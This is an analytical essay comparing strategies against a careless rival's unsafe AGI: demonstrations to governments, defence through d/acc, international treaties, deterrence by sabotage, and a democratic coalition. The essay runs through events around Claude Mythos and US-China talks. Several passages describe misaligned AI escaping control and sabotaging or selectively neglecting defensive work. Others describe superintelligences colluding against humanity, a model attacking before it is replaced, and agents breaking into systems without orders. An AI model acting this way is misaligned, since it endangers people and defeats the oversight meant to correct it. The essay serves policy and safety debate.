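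So Critch has not shown that institutions would act strongly enough, and Wentworth has not shown that a company acting alone would do better.

### What governments did about Claude Mythos

Four years after the posts, Anthropic gave a demonstration close to the one Critch had in mind. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It let a small group of vetted companies use it for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing, and discussed the model's abilities with American officials.

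That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five major banks, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell think the meeting undoubtedly reflected Anthropic's talks with the government. Bessent's department had stopped using Anthropic's products a month earlier, on the president's instructions, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks that Anthropic-class AI now poses a systemic cyber*. He still took the danger seriously, which supports Critch's claim that demonstrations can move outsiders.

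Rules took longer. According to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, Google, xAI and Microsoft agreed in May to let the government test their models. Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the United States against China. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, blamed objections the industry made by phone in the hours before the signing ceremony. The draft was voluntary and carried no penalties, so Lee thought the postponement showed how little even a very alarming disclosure could achieve.

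Trump signed the order four days after the article appeared. The commentator Zvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, concluded that doing nothing was no longer viable. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the debate over Mythos probably helped shape the order. OpenAI responded by asking for more, including compulsory testing before release, though The Decoder notes that such a rule would favour large companies like OpenAI.

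The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed them to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other partners. Lee had described the draft as allowing up to 90 days. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

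*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Mingyan Liu adds, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. No one outside the government is responsible for catching the director's mistakes.

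Ten days after Trump signed, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newer models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to ordinary users three days earlier. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government's letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

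Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil Fable a Mythos* reports that experts at Amazon had warned officials that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that a narrow flaw did not justify the recall, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic added safeguards and agreed to give officials early access to future models that could affect national security.

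These events match part of Critch's immune system. Through Project Glasswing and the clearinghouse, different institutions took steps towards more secure software without any one of them running the whole effort. The government also showed that it could get a dangerous model switched off within hours by sending a letter. But this worked because Anthropic controlled access to the model and obeyed. It would not work on an AI that had escaped or a model whose weights anyone could copy.

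None of these measures stopped anyone from training a more powerful system. The only compulsory one applied to the company that had disclosed the danger rather than to a careless rival. However, a report about Fable's safeguards prompted it, not the disclosure. The measure also shut out allies. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that Britain's AI minister responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty and pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. If other countries react by building more AI of their own, there will be more projects to watch.

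The testing scheme was due by 1 August, nearly four months after Anthropic's announcement, and developers could still refuse to join. At that pace, if a company finished a safe AGI in March and only then began to warn officials, a voluntary scheme might be in place by July, when its rival's unsafe system was due in September.

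## The case for defending the world instead of stopping other projects

If nobody stops the careless rival, its unsafe system will be running in September. Supporters of defence think the world could cope with that, provided safe systems are in wide use by then. They would let the rival continue and have the company spend its six months using its AGI on other people's behalf to fix software, watch for attacks, prepare for engineered diseases and study how to make later systems safe.

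The case for defending the world depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with using it to prevent that harm. If a single AI attacker could beat a hundred defenders as capable as itself, spreading safe AI would not protect anyone. If attack and defence are closer to even, the side with more money, computers and time should usually win, and the owners of safe systems could have far more of all three.

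### How safe systems could contain an unsafe one

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, and thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without a single decisive step. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

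Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as badly secured computers or profitable work that no person can do cheaply. An unsafe AGI that escaped into a world without other AGIs could take all of these. If safe systems had already been competing for them for six months, it would find many of the security holes fixed and much of the work done, so it would start with few resources.

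Christiano also doubts that the first dangerous system will have weapons far beyond anything before it. He expects that by the time an AI can build the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's examples, other AI systems will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have helped the defenders by radically advancing human research.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also predicts gradual change, with no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert AI research on its own and the wide deployment of powerful agents. An unsafe system would then emerge in a world where capable AI was already common, but defenders would have no pause in which to prepare.

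In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make AI safer, judge its risks and restrain its development, which lets them safely use more capable AI. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. The safety loop could produce software with machine-checked proofs of security, monitoring for rogue AI, and tools that detect attempts to manipulate people. Many people and systems would contribute, and he calls the combined result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

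Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform the world's defences but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He thinks developers should try to stay there as long as possible, but he is not sure the sweet spot exists or would last, and he still thinks they may need to slow down. This is a problem for anyone who hopes defence will make restraint unnecessary, because the careful company could hold its system at that level, but the rival would pass through it a few months later.

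### Copying the attacker's strategy

Christiano has a more general reason to expect that safe systems could keep up, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about certain games, in which one player can always do at least as well as the other by using the other's strategy. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do too. If this holds and unaligned systems have 1% of the world's resources, people with the other 99% should end up with about 99% of the influence.

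People would not have to guess the unaligned AI's plan, because their own AI systems could work out the best way to grow, such as buying computers or building factories, and carry it out for them.

The strategy-stealing assumption can fail because some goals are easier to pursue than others. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that it is easier to build AIs and institutions for goals that are easy to check. Progress toward a good society is harder to measure than progress toward acquiring as many computers as possible, which an AI can track by counting them. People may also have to stay alive to decide how to use their resources.

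Threats are another problem, because both sides can lose. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai describes a game in which player A can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and both players losing at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and every other outcome at 0.

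If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders, even though it moves first and has the same button as B.

A gives way because it would rather see B win than risk ruin. If it valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button instead. People facing an AI that meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering, so the game has little bearing on that case. It is more relevant to blackmail, where an AI that does not mind ruin demands something people could bear to lose.

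### Armour for the sheep

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, argues for speeding up technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He says they should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". According to 80,000 Hours, his earlier essay on the idea inspired a start-up programme at the incubator Entrepreneur First.

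Buterin applied this to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. His reply, *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings. The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

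This deterrent would not work on every AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months might attack as soon as it had any chance of winning.

Buterin would rather help the world defend itself ("armor the sheep") than stop every dangerous project ("hunt down all the wolves"). He thinks that destroying every rival's chips would leave everyone dependent on whoever destroyed them. If the one remaining AGI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would have a comparable system to resist it. He admits that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. But spreading them also gives careless people access to capable systems. He also does not think that publishing models is enough to justify racing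 to improve them.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, defends the AI 2027 scenario, which he helped write. He agrees that armour is preferable where possible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He also fears that safe systems six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the stronger system might find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their defences. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years.

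The importance of a six-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If capability, on some simple scale, doubles every year, a project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as the next one. If it doubles every month, the leading project is 64 times as capable. In the March and September example, the safe system has the lead, which is better for the defenders than the case Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed.

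Kokotajlo's worry about sabotage would still apply if the company was wrong to think its own AGI was safe. He imagined a misaligned system that works visibly on many defensive projects but neglects the few that could stop it. Davidson suggested that the company could ask human experts for their own list of the fifty most promising defences, and treat the absence of a great idea from the AI's list as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what such an omission meant. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to put in that much effort.

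Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of defence, also has a plan in case there is too little time to build defences. He would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running.

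### What defenders may not do

Defenders have to protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one success. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that the defenders would have to obey the law. A safe AGI acts for people or companies that a court can hold liable, so it needs permission to enter a stranger's computer, even to remove a rogue AI. The rogue AI can break into any computer it can reach and hire people with stolen money.

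Defenders who act legally can also raise money openly, earn public trust and work with the authorities. A government could go further and give a safe AGI the powers of a police force or an army. The AGI could then act without an owner's consent, but it would be more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Even an AI with police powers might have no grounds to act against a system that gained control without breaking any law.

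Vaccines that spread from person to person would raise the problem of consent in another form. They might stop an engineered plague much faster than clinics could, but they would reach people who had never agreed to take them, whereas an attacker can release the plague without anyone's permission.

The essay's remedy is many imperfect layers of defence. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But an attacker can look for a route with fewer layers. If defences stop 99.9% of cyberattacks but only 90% of biological attacks, a clever attacker will choose a biological attack. The essay calls this problem the "single domain theorem": if offence can win in one domain, and that is enough for a takeover, the other defences do not matter. This follows from the meaning of "enough", but it is a useful warning.

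### How long a good defence would last

Suppose there are 20 unsafe systems in the world, each with a 1% chance per year of attempting to cause a catastrophe, and defences stop 90% of attempts. Each system then has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.999^20, or about 98%. Over 50 years, the chance of avoiding one falls to 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

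| Unsafe systems | Attempts stopped | Chance of escaping catastrophe for 1 year | For 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 82% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 90% | 98% | 37% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% | 78% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.8% | 90% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A defence can look excellent after one year and still be likely to fail within a lifetime, and one that never improves will eventually fail. If the share of attempts that get through started at 10% and halved every ten years, the chance of failure over 50 years would be about 75%, and it would hardly rise after that.

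Cutting the number of unsafe systems from 20 to 2 helps as much as improving the defences from 90% to 99% effective. Preventing unsafe projects and defending against them therefore reduce the same risk, and a world that did some of each would need less of both. If nobody limited the number of systems and it grew by 10% a year, the world would have only about a 10% chance of getting through 50 years, even with 99% effective defences.

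The calculation treats every attempt as independent. Experts might instead be 90% sure that the defences would stop every attack and think there is a 10% chance they would stop none. The first year's figure would still be about 98%, but the figure for 50 years would be 90%, because defences that worked at all would keep working. Nobody could tell from one quiet year which of the two situations they were in.

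A real AI attacker that can plan would also choose when to attack, perhaps during a war or a power cut, and several unsafe systems may attack together. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Lukas Finnveden thought misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity if there was no aligned one. On the other hand, defenders would learn what to fix from each failed attack, which might also persuade governments to shut down the systems responsible. The model also leaves out disasters that kill many people without ending civilisation.

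### Cyber defence

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates cyberspace as moderately favourable to attackers today and biology as strongly favourable. The paper calls these ratings speculative, and they are based on judgement rather than measurement.

Buterin expects software to favour defenders eventually. If only attackers have an excellent bug-finding AI, they will find many holes, but software makers with equally good tools can find those holes before release. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software and in cases where it is hard to say what the program should do. Critical systems could become very secure, especially if AI can prove that their code does what it should. As evidence, he cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI-generated survey. He acknowledges that cybersecurity experts are generally less optimistic.

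Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 applied this strategy by giving defenders a head start, though probably a short one. Open-weight models were estimated to trail Mythos in cyber skills by four to seven months. If that estimate was right, anyone would be able to download a model about as good between August and November. Defenders had until then to find the flaws, write the fixes and get users to install them.

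Installing the repairs may be the hardest part. Once a repair is public, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw, as the open-weight model did in the Firefox test. Finding flaws faster could therefore make people who are slow to update less safe for a time. A browser can update itself within days, but the software in a hospital scanner or a water pump may go years without an update. The number of flaws Mythos found would be a poor measure of success without the share of machines that received the repairs.

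Open-weight models also make the head start hard to extend, because their developers cannot cut off a user who starts using the model for attacks, as they could if it ran only on their own servers.

Yudkowsky doubts that defences will arrive in time. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, he asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead to show him an AI that can talk someone out of a psychosis brought on by AI, and to explain why nobody had built it beforehand. This is only one example, and the early access to Mythos supports the opposite view. But Mythos's developer knew of the danger before release and could decide who got access first.

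### Biological defence

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that three defenses could together cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. He attributes a factor of four to cleaner air, three to telling people immediately when they are infected, and 1.5 to strengthening the immune system, which multiply to 18. He says a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

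In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut brings this down to one or fewer, so the disease dies out. A tenfold cut, the bottom of Buterin's range, would leave each patient infecting 1.2 to 1.8 others, and measles would keep spreading. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, and that nearly everyone has all three. Buterin offers the factors as rough guesses and cites no trials for them. They are estimates of what defences might achieve and are not evidence of how much AI already helps someone to make a pathogen.

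Better monitoring could make up for some of this. Buterin wants devices that read the genetic sequence of any virus in the air, because ordinary tests find only viruses whose sequence is already known. These devices might detect a pathogen early, even if it spread for weeks before harming anyone. He concedes that a biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous. His figures also leave out mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

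Biological attackers face an obstacle that cyberattackers don't, because somebody has to make the pathogen in a laboratory with materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. But biological defences spread much more slowly than software. A company can copy a software fix to a billion machines at almost no cost, while someone has to buy and install every air filter. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes a city where a new pandemic does little harm because most people have clean air and carry a device that detects the virus. He sets the story in 2042, seventeen years after he wrote it, but the company with the first safe AGI has six months.

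## The case for leaving prevention to states

Defences that take years to build, such as cleaning a city's air by 2042, don't protect against something that one person can do next year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that if a technology lets a single actor destroy civilisation, lasting protection requires policing that reliably stops people before they act, and global governance strong enough to hold every state to the same rules.

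Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are useful technologies, and grey balls, which do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot uninvent a technology.

In one of Bostrom's examples, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to make one, a world of eight billion would still contain 8,000 would-be bombers. Persuading half of them to give up would leave 4,000, so Bostrom sees little hope in improving people's motives. He also does not expect the whole world to stop inventing things. The remaining options are policing, to deal with individuals, and global governance, to deal with states that might gain from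 striking first or from ignoring a shared danger.

The policing would have to be extreme. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, while a computer checks the recordings for signs of bomb-making. He does not claim that the world is vulnerable enough to require this, and he warns that a government with such powers could become a lasting tyranny.

Unlike the bombers, the managers of a careless AGI project do not want a catastrophe, though they could still cause one, and they need thousands of specialised chips that very few factories can make. As long as chips remain this hard to make, states can watch data centres instead of everybody. People who accept this still disagree about whether states should halt AGI together, threaten one another, or form an alliance that stays ahead of everyone else.

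### An international halt

Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

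The halt would begin before anyone had an AGI able to automate AI research, so it would bar the careful company from finishing its system in March as well as the rival from finishing in September. Scher and colleagues accept this because they believe that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align an advanced AI. On that view, no inspector could certify the company's AGI as safe.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would cover training new models of a size that was already ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

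The coalition would enforce these limits by forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, they would pass the lower threshold in a week and reach the upper one in two years. A small group could therefore cheat on the lower limit fairly easily, but it would need a long time or many more chips to train anything on the banned scale.

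Inspectors first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police trace sales, look for unusual power consumption, make surprise inspections and encourage whistleblowers. They reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Once inspectors found a data centre, they would have continuing physical access to it and check whether its chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would also work on tamper-resistant devices in the chips, which could reduce the number of inspections.

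Limiting chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year, and a single invention can reduce it as much as years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it 7.2-fold. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

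A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors can't detect ideas by their electricity use. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview and watch. They would also restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research. This would catch people who tested their ideas at a monitored site, but not those who kept the ideas for a secret one.

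States that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls, then diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a project. Scher and colleagues do not list these means but compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. On the risk of abuse, Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to produce tyranny, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. However, this reply matters only if they are too pessimistic about alignment, since nobody would command a superintelligence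 that had escaped control.

A partial halt would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years, unless the two also enforced it elsewhere. Even a full agreement could fail if a state ran a secret project. Leaders who suspected one would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues considered proposing that all AI chips be dismantled, which might force a cheating state to spend a decade rebuilding, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI.

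Timing may be their biggest problem. The draft controls training, and they say that if a dangerous system already existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would be much more intrusive. They say the same of AI that can do a substantial part of AI research. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that panellists at a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026 agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help.

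A developer under this treaty would declare its chips, admit inspectors, let them question its staff and stop trying to build AGI. If it had already finished one, it would probably have to switch the system off or hand it over. Its safety work might still be useful, because one suggested condition for ending the halt is a single AI project under worldwide monitoring.

### From the pivotal act to a treaty

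Yudkowsky made the pivotal act famous, but by March 2023 he was asking governments to stop AGI instead. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In a TIME article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", he said this was too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every GPU sold and lower the limit on computing power for training as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

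A treaty would serve the same purpose as "burn all GPUs", but states would act instead of the builder of an aligned AI. Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to build the aligned AI that a pivotal act needs, whereas states already have the inspectors and weapons that a treaty needs. The public alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also made it easier to imagine governments acting. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time.

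Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. They suggest that no one be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a stricter limit than the one in their colleagues' draft.

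The draft treaty departs less from Yudkowsky's earlier position than it seems to. He had already said that restraint would only delay the danger unless hardware and software both stopped improving everywhere, and the draft's limits on chips and research are meant to meet that condition. But he had also challenged Critch to get dangerous virus research banned first, and that challenge now applies to his own proposal, which needs even more cooperation. Yudkowsky defends the treaty as the best course left, without claiming that it is likely to happen.

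### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States that cannot agree on a halt might still frighten one another into holding back. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that this is already possible. A state that gets close to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and they may die along with everyone else if it loses control. They therefore have a strong reason to disable the project first. Each state knows this and so has a reason not to seek dominance.

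Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The measures become more severe in steps:

1. Spies find out what the other state is building.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the training run, for instance by tampering with data or chips.
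3. The state openly attacks the power supply or cooling of the data centres through computer networks.
4. It bombs the data centres.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They want states to make these steps known in advance, to avoid misunderstandings, and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to use inspections to reassure each other that a project is not a bid for dominance.

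MAIM is harder to maintain than the nuclear standoff. A nuclear state only has to refrain from launching its missiles, and everyone can see if it launches them. Under MAIM, a state has to keep work that its companies do every day from going too far, so its rivals need to know how far that work has gone.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025) that states would struggle to track a rival's progress. A project's computing power is a poor guide, as DeepSeek showed by coming close to the leading models with much less. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies could report it, and more aggressive spying could itself raise tensions. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information, and that a determined intelligence service can penetrate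 the leading projects because they have large staffs and enormous data centres.

This is a good answer about whether a project exists, but a weaker one about how far it has progressed. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that even a model's developer might not foresee when it will exceed its limits, according to The Free Press Journal. A foreign spy is unlikely to predict this better than the developer can.

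Another difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to AI research that runs with almost no human involvement, because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But companies automate research gradually, so there will be no clear moment when they go too far. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear states also leave their limits vague, and that uncertainty can make a rival more careful. That argument seems more convincing for an invasion, which a government has to order, than for automation, which a company may reach through hundreds of small improvements.

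Sabotage could also start a war. Defenders of MAIM reply that a state would begin with quiet measures, and that letting a rival gain superintelligence would be more dangerous. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is a partial precedent. It wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war, but it only delayed the programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

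AI accidents add a danger that the nuclear standoff did not have. OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems without orders. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to show the other that the intrusion was accidental. He calls a hotline "a step in the right direction" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Under MAIM, a government might easily mistake such an accident for the start of a sabotage campaign.

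If prevention were left to states, a company that built a safe AGI would be an obvious target for sabotage. Proof that the system was safe would not protect the company, because rival states also fear a safe AGI in an enemy's hands. The company would have to report its progress to its own government and perhaps supply evidence to foreign inspectors too. The government would decide whether to sabotage a rival building an unsafe AGI. If the company attacked on its own, the rival's state would probably treat the attack as the bid for dominance it had been watching for.

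### A coalition of democracies

Deterrence is meant to keep any state from getting too far ahead, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argues that powerful AI will be the main source of any nation's military and economic strength, and that a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent.

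Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI chips and chipmaking machines among its members and deny both to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, build AI-driven cyberdefences and drones together, share intelligence and refuse to use AI for repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with countries that already agree and later admit others that met its standards. Amodei hopes the benefits of membership would eventually bring in the whole world.

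A careless project inside the coalition would have to follow the coalition's safety laws, including tests before release. The coalition's main tool against a project outside it would be to limit the supply of chips, which would slow the project but not make it safer. Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead. American officials seem to agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

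One objection is that the coalition would speed up the race it is trying to win. If falling three years behind would leave a state hopelessly outmatched in war, every state outside the coalition has a strong reason to hurry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly argue that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence relies on China accepting permanent inferiority, when China might instead steal the technology or attack. Scher and colleagues mention an earlier essay by Amodei as an example of racing ahead while slowing opponents, and prefer a treaty that includes China from the start.

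Denying a rival chips also encourages it to make its own. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Washington lets China buy, as China tries to develop its own. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump making the same point: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." But China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, so the controls have added to this effort but didn't start it.

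Amodei could reply that other countries will race in any case, and that a longer lead leaves time for caution. If chip controls stretch the lead from three months to nine, the leading developers could spend six months on safety work without falling behind. But they might not, because a coalition meant to stay ahead may always find a reason to keep its whole lead, and several developers inside it would still be competing with one another. Amodei's company would also profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, though that does not make his argument wrong.

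American policy in late 2026 resembles only part of his plan. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. Yet he told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. A coalition that attracts members by sharing chips would have to be more generous to friendly countries than current American policy is, and possibly stricter with China.

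In Amodei's plan, a developer would submit its system to outside testers, protect the weights, report serious incidents promptly and help the government against major attackers. It would also be an important military supplier, because the coalition's drones and cyberdefences would depend on its AI. Amodei thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such systems, so he does not want the developer to hand everything over. For now he compares AI to aircraft, which need approval before they fly. He expects governments may need harsher measures if AI becomes more like material for nuclear weapons.

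### Where American and Chinese talks stand

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries set up a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue's first session, and the two sides planned another for 27 November.

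*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the aims as preventing misunderstandings and exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods could help with a careless project if the companies concerned used them, but it would not oblige them to do so.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

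Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. This was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win. But that same week he told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out anything like MIRI's treaty. Some American politicians want restrictions like the treaty's at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

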